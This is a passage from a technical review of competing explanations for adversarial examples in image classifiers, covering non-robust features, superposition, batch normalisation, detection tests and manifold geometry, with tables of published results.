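In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), examined the version of the relabelled dataset with random targets. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the labels, but the attack may then nudge it by 0.1 towards each new label, which creates a weak correlation that a network could learn. Goh measured this effect by training a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. It classified 23.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after training on the random-target data, but only 6.81% after training on the next-class data, which is worse than guessing.

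Robust features therefore explain part of the random-target result. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the CIFAR-10 total in the original paper is 63.3%, which would make the share larger. In the next-class version, robust features point to the wrong label, so the objection does not undermine that experiment. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team's reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say they designed that version partly to rule out such leakage.

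Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the network under attack, t the target class, y the correct label and fᵢ the ten other networks. The image has to fool f while the others still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these images. The table gives the results for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

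| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Test images given the correct label after training | Test images given the next class after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new attack fooled its target network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network. A network trained on the attack's images learned nothing that helped it predict the correct labels. Adversarial examples can therefore come from flaws in one particular network.

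Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Its images are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The pixel values are near −1 or 1, so a simple classifier can withstand pixel changes of up to 0.9. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01, although it had been robust after one pass through the data.

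Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said their point was that removing flaws from models will not be enough, and that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples are always features or that the dataset is the only cause. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images did not transfer and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, as their account of transfer predicts. Their further claim, that networks trained on the next-class data rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones, is less well supported. It fits their own figures of 43.7% and 16.2%, but Nakkiran's PGD results under the ℓ∞ limit suggest the opposite.

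Nakkiran calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural data and differs only on altered images. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, similarly shows that adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one can produce a feature that fits the definition. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their formal definition allows such mixtures but reply that their experiment rules them out. An attack on one would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would link the robust part to the wrong class and fail on the test set, whereas their networks succeeded.

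Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the relabelled images simply pass on what the first network had learned, as happens when one network trains on another's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the first network passes on its features. But if those features did not predict labels on natural images, the new network would have done poorly on the test set.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

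Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They trained four more networks with the same design as the attacked one and averaged their predictions. They measured how far an attack moved this average prediction, and divided that by the typical difference in the average prediction between natural images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack moves the other networks' predictions about as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 suggests a flaw specific to the attacked network.

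On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, many successful attacks at small ε had scores near 0, and at larger ε most attacks changed shared features. Adversarially trained networks resisted the low-scoring attacks well, and attackers needed an ε of about 32/255 to change shared features substantially. Adversarial training therefore seems both to remove flaws in the individual network and to reduce its reliance on fragile features.

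Using the score means assuming that a perturbation that transfers has changed real features, so it cannot be used to test the shared-feature explanation of transfer. But the two kinds of example also respond differently to random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. When Crawford and colleagues applied these to adversarial images, ordinary PGD examples kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Examples built by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

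### Features that help only with classification

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They used the robustified and control datasets described above to train networks by four methods:

- Supervised learning, which uses the labels.
- Contrastive learning, which matches different versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches.
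- Diffusion, which removes added noise.

Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training, comparable to backdoors.

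The comparison with backdoors goes too far, because a backdoor trigger predicts a label only where someone has planted it, whereas non-robust features predict labels on unmodified test images. A pattern can predict those labels and still not help a network fill in a missing patch of an image. Li and colleagues took these features from supervised networks, which might have biased their results, but features taken from the other kinds of network also transferred poorly.

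Their results limit the explanation of transfer. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture and data were the same. A shared dataset is therefore not enough for two networks to learn the same fragile features. They may also need similar training objectives.

### Superposition

A more recent proposal places the weakness in how a network stores features. Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer, and since there are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

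aⱼ + Σ_(i≠j) aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

Interference is the sum of what other features add to a target feature's reading because they overlap with it. It is usually small on natural images, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many at the same time. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising every one of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading, although each feature adds only 0.005.

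Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both.

The evidence from a real network, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks have less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the weaker FGSM raised it only to 128.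 But Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in the ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed.

They interpret the relabelling experiment differently from Ilyas and colleagues. In their account, a perturbation activates a mixture of genuinely useful features that interfere with one another, and a new network trained on the perturbed data recovers some of them. The fragility then comes from the mixing, and the features themselves may be sound.

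Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made this view more precise. They trained small networks to identify which of k classes had the most evidence in the input, after compressing the input to m dimensions. They derived the best attack from the network's weights, and PGD found nearly the same attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When m equalled k, the classes no longer had to overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

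The same experiments suggest that attacks may also transfer because networks arrange their features in similar ways. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random initializations arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data made the arrangements nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the final layer of a vision transformer and compared each attack's effect on unrelated classes with the effect expected from interference. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but 0.16 with ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional network had a clean accuracy of only 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Without an explicit bottleneck, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79 as they increased weight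 decay. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and that other causes may matter more in some networks.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts. Elimadi used a small reconstruction network like that of Gorton and Lewis, and multiplied 30 features by 6.0 to represent robust features and 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them. The adversarially trained network had less superposition because it had fewer features to store.

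This supports a link but is not a strong test of it. The attack was several times larger than the largest value a weak feature could take, so those features were of little use under attack. The network also reconstructed its inputs instead of classifying them, and Elimadi chose sparsity levels at which the two kinds of training were already known to differ.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

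More clean data and less overfitting should remove adversarial examples that come from flaws in one model, but not those that come from fragile features, because x₂ in the earlier example predicts the label however many images the network is trained on. The relabelling experiment succeeds with PGD and fails with Nakkiran's attack, which shows that both kinds exist.

The fragile-feature and superposition accounts differ most clearly on what would happen if the network had more dimensions but the data stayed the same. The classifier that relies on x₂ has only two features to store and already has room for both, so extra dimensions would not protect it. In Stevinson and colleagues' classification task, though, extra dimensions removed the vulnerability completely. Testing this on real images would require networks with different amounts of superposition but similar clean accuracy and training.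 The vision transformers do not meet this requirement, because narrowing their final layer also lowered their accuracy.

Whether attacks transfer between networks could also distinguish the two accounts. If shared features are enough, two networks that learn the same features should be vulnerable to the same attacks. If superposition is the cause, an attack on one network should fail on the other when they arrange those features differently. The poor transfer between training methods fits either account, since the methods may lead networks to learn different features or to arrange the same ones differently.

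Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric account that does not refer to individual features. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while the natural images of a class had roughly 20. A set that large passes close to almost every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. They predicted that networks with lower-dimensional sets would be more robust, and found this correlation across 18 networks. Superposition or a reliance on fragile features might itself enlarge these sets, so the correlation does not rule out either explanation.

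## The view that clean and adversarial images are two domains

Another explanation treats clean and adversarial images as two domains, as different to a network as photographs and paintings. On this view, a network loses accuracy because it has to use one set of weights for both. The best-known version came from a puzzle involving batch normalisation, a common network component, and hybrid adversarial training, which uses clean and adversarial images together.

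### Batch normalisation

Each filter in an image network produces a channel, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. Channels can differ greatly in size, and their sizes drift during training. Batch normalisation (BN) keeps them in a steady range by replacing each number x with

γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

- μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. These are the layer's statistics, which come straight from the data. The layer also keeps running averages of them for use in testing, so that the answer for one image does not depend on the rest of the batch.
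- γ and β are the scale and offset. They are ordinary weights, and training adjusts them by gradient descent.

Suppose a channel averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. After normalisation, the clean images centre on −0.71 and the adversarial images on 0.71, so the batch statistics fit neither group. Separate BN layers would centre both groups on zero and give each its own scale and offset.

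### The ImageNet experiments

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They set ε = 16/255, four times RobustBench's ImageNet limit. Their PGD attack pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, with 30 steps in training and 2,000 in testing.

| Training images | BN layers | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
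| Clean and adversarial | Shared | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | Single set | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial | Separate, tested with the adversarial set | 38.3% |

Leaving the clean images out of training nearly doubled robust accuracy, and training on both kinds of image with separate BN layers for each achieved almost the same robust accuracy. The network with separate layers scored 79.3% on clean images when tested with its clean BN layers, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained on clean images alone. Both sets of BN layers used the same convolutional filters.

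Xie and Yuille concluded that clean and adversarial images come from two domains, and that BN fails when it estimates one set of statistics for the mixture. They also supported this view by plotting the running statistics of 20 channels, which differed markedly between the two sets of layers, and by citing earlier work that had trained classifiers to tell adversarial images from clean ones.

Even if the two-domain view is right, it explains only the harm from mixing clean and adversarial images in training. A network trained only on adversarial images had one domain to learn and still misclassified about 61% of adversarial test images. Xie and Yuille suggest that adversarial images form a more complex distribution, which needs a deeper network, and they found that robustness kept improving up to 638 layers. This argument about capacity would apply whether or not adversarial images formed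 a separate domain.

With separate layers, the user must also choose which set to use at test time, without knowing whether an image is adversarial. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both options on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With the adversarial layers, a ResNet-18 had 82.77% clean accuracy and 46.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, a gap of about 37 points. With the clean layers, it had 94.91% and 0.10%.

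### AdvProp

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used separate BN layers to raise clean accuracy. Its method, AdvProp, trains on clean and adversarial images, then discards the adversarial BN layers and classifies every image with the clean ones. The training attacks are mild, with ε between 1/255 and 4/255. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet.

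| Network | Clean images only | Both, shared BN | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| EfficientNet-B8 | 84.8% | not given | 85.5% |

The benefit was larger on difficult images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks often misclassify, AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7%.

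Separate layers turned a loss of accuracy into a gain for ResNet-152, but for EfficientNet-B7 they added only 0.1 points over mixed training with shared layers. Xie and colleagues think that larger networks benefit less because they learn a common representation of the two domains. To test this, they ran clean images through the adversarial layers, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in the smallest EfficientNet and 1.9 points in B7. They interpret the drop as a measure of how far apart the domains are. But switching layers changes the learned scale and offset as well as the statistics, so those learned weights may cause part of the drop.

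An extra set of layers for images that are not adversarial can also improve accuracy. When Xie and colleagues added a third set for images altered by ordinary augmentation, such as rotation, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9% in the smallest network but did not change in B7.

Recent papers still use the two-domain view. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) cites an "inherent domain shift" as its reason for separate BN layers, and *DisCoPatch* (2025) attributes BN's difficulties in adversarial settings to the different distributions of clean and adversarial samples.

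### Statistics or learned weights

Xie and Yuille credited the separate statistics, but their method had also duplicated the scale and offset. *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) tested the two changes separately. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with shared statistics but a separate scale and offset for each kind of image, reached a robust accuracy of more than 34%, matching a network with fully separate layers. When the two kinds of image shared the statistics, scale and offset, robust accuracy fell almost to zero.

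Rebuffi and colleagues also tried layer normalisation and group normalisation, which compute their statistics from one image at a time. A mixed batch cannot distort these statistics, so on Xie and Yuille's account the networks should have stayed robust. They did so only when each kind of image had its own scale and offset. Xie and Yuille had reported that group normalisation worked as well as separate BN layers. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the attack Xie and Yuille used, which had to produce one particular wrong answer and was therefore weaker than one that can produce any wrong answer.

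An adapter is a small set of weights reserved for one kind of input in a network that otherwise shares all its weights. Rebuffi and colleagues looked for the smallest adapter that would work in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them together with an extra list of numbers called the classification token. They gave the network a second classification token for adversarial images, which added 768 weights to its 86 million.

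| Training on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both, tested with the clean token | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Both, tested with the adversarial token | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Swapping one 768-number token for another was enough to switch the network between almost no robust accuracy and nearly 50%. Blending the two tokens gave intermediate levels of clean and robust accuracy. The token is not part of any normalisation layer, so the benefit of separate weights does not depend on correcting batch normalisation statistics.

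Zhang and colleagues also tested the remaining combination, separate statistics with a shared scale and offset. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, which use the adversarial copy of any part the network duplicated.

| Statistics | Scale and offset | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.06% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77% | 46.19% | 23.14% |
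| Shared | Separate | 81.86% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49% | 42.96% | 10.64% |

A separate scale and offset recovered nearly all the robustness at both attack sizes. Separate statistics recovered most of it at 8/255 but less than half at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues present these results as a refutation of Xie and Yuille. That claim is too strong for the smaller attack, where separating the statistics alone raised robust accuracy by almost 36 points.

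The same network gives another reason to doubt the two-domain view. When Zhang and colleagues tested it at 8/255 with the statistics from clean images, its robust accuracy was 42.95%, almost the same as with the adversarial statistics, and its clean accuracy rose to 89.22%. If clean and adversarial images were far apart, using the clean statistics should have reduced robust accuracy more. At 16/255, it did reduce robust accuracy to zero.

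At 8/255, the network that shared everything collapsed only under AutoAttack. Under 10-step PGD, it classified 49.75% of images correctly, compared with 51.33% for the network with fully separate layers. Distorted statistics should hurt accuracy under PGD too. The pattern looks more like the failures of one-step training, which also left networks robust only to weak attacks.

### What the running statistics measure

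Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in Xie and Yuille's plot. The statistics of a BN layer depend on both the images and the weights of earlier layers, including their scales and offsets. Suppose an earlier layer has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0 for clean images, and a scale of 2 and an offset of 3 for adversarial ones. If the same batch were sent down both paths, that layer's output would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the clean path, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on the adversarial path. The next BN layer would then record different statistics for the same images.

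To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and offsets for clean and adversarial images. The difference in statistics then almost vanished at every layer. They also replaced the robust network's statistics with new ones computed by sending clean images through the adversarial path. Accuracy under AutoAttack went from 46.19% to 46.55%. When they instead copied the statistics from the clean path, accuracy fell to 9.16%. The statistics have to match the network's weights, but it makes little difference whether they come from clean or adversarial images.

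A comparison with random noise gave a similar result. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, noise of size 16/255 lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while adversarial changes of the same size lowered it to zero. Both shifted the BN statistics by about the same amount, so the size of that shift cannot explain the loss of accuracy.

These measurements do not prove that the two distributions are close, because a mean and a standard deviation discard most of the information in a channel. Suppose a feature is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, with equal numbers of each. An attack that moves every cat to −1 and every dog to 1 leaves the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, but a classifier that relies on the feature now gets every image wrong. BN statistics pool all the classes, so they can stay the same even when an attack gives one class the features of another.

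### The two-task hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues propose that hybrid training gives a network two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness to attack, and that separate weights help because the tasks conflict. Networks that learn several tasks often share their early layers and have separate final ones. Zhang and colleagues tried this design at ε = 16/255, with shared BN layers and two final linear classifiers. Under AutoAttack, the adversarial classifier reached 16.50% accuracy and the clean one 1.30%. Separate BN layers produce a similar gap, but with greater robustness.

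They also tried to reduce the conflict without adding weights. They kept a single set of BN layers and added a penalty, similar to the one in TRADES, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's outputs for the clean and adversarial versions of each image. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. At ε = 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly more than separate BN layers had achieved. Clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%, which accounts for just over half of the reduction in the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy.

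The KL result shows that mixed training can produce robustness with a single set of statistics, scales and offsets. It is weaker evidence for two tasks rather than two domains, because someone who believed in two domains might also try to make the network's outputs on them match. Such penalties also don't always work so well. Xie and Yuille had added one that matched the raw scores for each pair of images, and robust accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 20.9% to 23.0%.

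The two-task hypothesis fits the adapter experiments better, since most of the weights that had to differ were learned. But it explains little about why the tasks conflict. They would conflict if the network relied on fragile features for clean accuracy, or if it had too little capacity.

### Detection as evidence

Xie and Yuille's other argument was that classifiers can tell adversarial images from clean ones. Statistical tests address this more directly by asking whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which uses a function k that scores how similar two images are:

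MMD² = average k(clean, clean′) + average k(query, query′) − 2 · average k(clean, query)

If the query images come from the same distribution as the clean ones, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The tester can decide how large a value is suspicious with a permutation test, which *USAD* (2026) describes as repeatedly pooling the two sets and redividing them at random. If few of the random divisions give a value as large as the original, the two sets probably come from different distributions.

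In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), a test of this kind detected the difference in all 200 repetitions with 50 adversarial examples for most datasets and models. The exceptions included attacks on decision trees trained on MNIST. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) repeated the MMD experiment with a stronger attack and found the test ineffective. It also showed that attackers could bypass ten detection methods.

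In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attributed the MMD test's earlier failure to detect adversarial data to how researchers had used it. In their own test, they measured similarity with a deep network instead of a simple formula, tuned the test for maximum sensitivity, and accounted for dependence among adversarial examples. This test detected a difference, and they concluded that natural and adversarial data come from different distributions.

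That conclusion is probably right for the attacks they tested, but it gives little support to the two-domain explanation. With enough images, a sensitive test would also flag a set with faint random noise, which barely affects accuracy. When attackers can produce images that fool both the classifier and the detector, the detector must have been picking up traces of particular attacks rather than something every adversarial example has to contain. This is to be expected if the distribution is induced, since each combination of attack and network produces its own.

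### A bound on adversarial error

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, connect distributional difference to error more formally. For two classes, they prove that

adversarial error ≤ clean error + d

where d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the clean and adversarial distributions give to any one set of images. They assume that an attack never changes an image's correct label.

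To prove the inequality, let B be the set of images that the classifier gets wrong. The clean error is the probability of B under the clean distribution, and the adversarial error is its probability under the adversarial distribution. The difference between these probabilities is at most the largest such difference over all sets, which is d/2, so the bound holds even with d replaced by d/2.

Every successful attack therefore changes the distribution. If an attack raises the error from 5% to 55%, the probability of drawing a misclassified image has risen by 50 percentage points. As with the Wasserstein description of attacks, this is true whatever causes the network to fail, so it does not explain the failure. It also does not make attacks easy to detect, because the detector cannot identify which images the classifier gets wrong.

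Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues use the bound to argue that detectors should still work against attackers who know about them. Such an attacker has to make the adversarial distribution more like the clean one to evade the detector, and this limits the damage. The argument is incomplete because d is hard to estimate from samples, so their detector measures MMD instead, and an attacker might lower the MMD while d stays large.

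Their defence, also called DDAD, examines images in batches of 100. If the MMD between a batch and a set of known clean images is below a threshold, the batch goes straight to an ordinary classifier. Otherwise it first passes through a network trained to remove adversarial changes. The attacks in the table are designed against the whole defence, and each comparison uses the most robust adversarially trained network of the same architecture.

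| Dataset and limit | Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Adversarial training | 87.51% | 63.38% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | DDAD | 94.16% | 67.53% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | DDAD | 78.61% | 53.85% |

Clean and adversarial accuracy both rose on both datasets, although on CIFAR-10 the gap between them grew from about 24 to 27 points. These scores apply to batches that are entirely clean or entirely adversarial. When a batch is mostly clean, the detector often treats all of it as clean, so an attacker who puts one adversarial image in a batch with 99 clean ones may face only the undefended classifier. Athalye and colleagues also showed that defences that clean up images before classifying them have a poor record against later attacks.

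### Training by domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is a set of methods for making a network trained in one domain work in another. If clean and adversarial images are two domains, these methods should improve robustness. Song, Wang and colleagues tried them before Xie and Yuille's experiments, in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018). They trained on clean images and one-step adversarial examples, and penalized differences between the two groups in the means and covariances of the network's scores. They also added a term that pulled images of the same class together, because two groups can match overall while their classes do not, as in the example of the swapped cats and dogs.

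On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, the added terms raised accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 58.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 84.8%. When Song and colleagues added the same terms to PGD training, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.0% to 60.2% with no change in clean accuracy. Adding them to PGD training slightly lowered robustness on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

Song and colleagues also measured the distance between the scores for clean and adversarial images on Fashion-MNIST, at ε = 0.1.

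| Training | Accuracy, FGSM | Distance, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Distance, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 2.174 | 0.1% | 5.287 |
| One-step adversarial | 88.8% | 5.353 | 7.4% | 2.909 |
| Ensemble adversarial | 89.0% | 5.120 | 4.3% | 1.239 |
| Domain adaptation | 78.2% | 0.005 | 68.6% | 0.019 |

Domain adaptation brought clean and adversarial images closer together and made the network far more robust to PGD. The other rows do not fit the idea that distance causes the errors. One-step training more than doubled the distance between clean and FGSM-altered images, yet accuracy on the altered images rose from 8.3% to 88.8%. Under PGD, ensemble training produced a smaller distance than one-step training but was less accurate. The distances also depend on the size of each network's scores, so comparisons between networks are rough.

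Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell the features of clean images from those of adversarial ones, while the main network learned features that would fool it. They started from a standard bound in domain adaptation, which resembles the one in *DDAD* but measures the difference between features and adds a constant. In the usual theory, this constant is the combined error of the best single classifier on both domains. In the swapped cats and dogs example, the two sets of features have identical distributions and the clean error is zero, but the adversarial error is 100%, so the constant has to account for all of it. Bashivan and colleagues reduced this problem by also giving the discriminator the labels.

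Their discriminator's estimate of the distance closely followed the clean-adversarial gap across several attacks and values of ε. The gains in robustness were less consistent across attacks. On CIFAR-10, their best version had 59.38% accuracy under PGD, compared with 53.3% for TRADES and 40.07% for standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it had 37.33%, below TRADES (43.48%) and about a point above standard adversarial training (36.14%).

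## The view that adversarial inputs lie outside the natural data

A more specific version of the separate-domain account places adversarial images just outside the region that natural images occupy. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Researchers usually assume that natural images lie near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Training uses only examples from this surface, so it determines the network's answers there and leaves them more or less arbitrary elsewhere. An attacker can then cause a wrong answer by moving an image a short distance off the surface.

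There is good evidence that ordinary attacks move inputs off the data manifold, but much less that this causes the errors. Random noise also moves inputs off the manifold, and it usually does little harm.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed an early version of this account as an alternative to the linear explanation. According to the linear explanation, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the score, so images with more pixels should be easier to attack. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the changes needed to fool them were equally visible.

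Their own explanation concerns the angle of the decision boundary. Suppose two classes differ along one direction and hardly vary along another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction leaves nearly every image on the same side, because the images barely extend that way. But the boundary now lies close to the data, so a short step off the data crosses it.

For normally distributed data, tilting the boundary from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂ changes the label of this share of images:

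(1/π) · [ arctan(r · tan θ₂) − arctan(r · tan θ₁) ]

Here r is the standard deviation along the low-variance direction divided by that along the other. With r = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. The distance from a class's average image to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so the same tilt reduces that distance by a factor of more than six.

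To check whether training produces such tilts, Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers on the 3s and 7s with different amounts of regularisation, which discourages large weights. The weights pointed within about 4° of the line joining the average 3 and the average 7 when regularisation was strong, and about 83° away from it when regularisation was weak. Test error was lowest at intermediate regularisation, so the largest tilts came from overfitting. They conjectured that adversarial examples for deep networks have the same cause.

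The experiments support this only for linear classifiers, and a tilt can have causes other than overfitting. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier should give a large weight to a low-variance direction that reliably separates the classes. Tanay and Griffin allow for tilts that improve accuracy, and the success of the relabelling experiment suggests that deep networks have many such tilts. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing tilt along low-variance directions. This could be true whether the tilt comes from overfitting or from directions that help separate the classes.

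### Low probability under a generative model

A generative model can estimate how probable an image is, even though nobody has an exact description of the manifold of natural photographs. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used a PixelCNN, which estimates the probability of each colour value in an image from the values before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives a probability for the whole image. They trained the PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images, then attacked a separate classifier with changes of up to 8/255. The PixelCNN typically gave the attacked images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those of clean images, although its training used no information about the attacks or the classifier.

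Song, Nowozin and colleagues concluded that networks fail on adversarial images because these images lie in low-probability regions, where training provides too few examples. But random noise with the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations also lowered the images' probability, without the same loss of accuracy. The researchers attributed the difference to a bias that many neural networks share. Low probability alone therefore does not explain the errors. A full explanation must also show why networks fail in some directions off the data manifold and not in others.

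They also built a defence on this idea, PixelDefend, which goes through an image one colour value at a time, moves each to the most probable value within a small range, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They reported that it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%. Athalye and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended by PixelDefend from 95% to 9% with changes of about 8/255. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

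### The cost of covering the surroundings

The off-manifold account also offers a reason why adversarial training falls short. To withstand changes of size ε, a network must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, but adversarial training teaches the correct answer only inside balls of radius ε around the training images. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) prove that, for a fixed number of training points, the share of the tube's volume covered by these balls shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows. The codimension is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the manifold.

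For example, suppose the training points form a grid on a flat, two-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space, and the grid is just fine enough for the balls to cover the surface. The balls then cover at most π/d of the tube's volume, which is 31% in 10 dimensions, 3% in 100 and 0.1% in 3,072. The share is small in high dimensions because each ball narrows from the surface to a point at the edge of the tube, and nearly all of the tube's volume is close to that edge.

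Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, with 450 training points. After PGD training at ε = 1, attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and more easily as the codimension rose. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point withstood every attack in the same test. More training points made the PGD-trained network more robust.

The volume argument assumes that a network may behave arbitrarily outside the balls. Real networks extrapolate, so they may still classify points there correctly. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not a general solution either, since Khoury and Hadfield-Menell fooled one on MNIST with an attack designed for it.

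In another experiment, they measured the direction of attacks on ordinary networks trained to separate two concentric circles. Most FGSM changes pointed almost straight off the circles. The last column of the table gives the share expected for random directions, which follows from geometry alone.

| Codimension | FGSM changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random changes within 10° of perpendicular |
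|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

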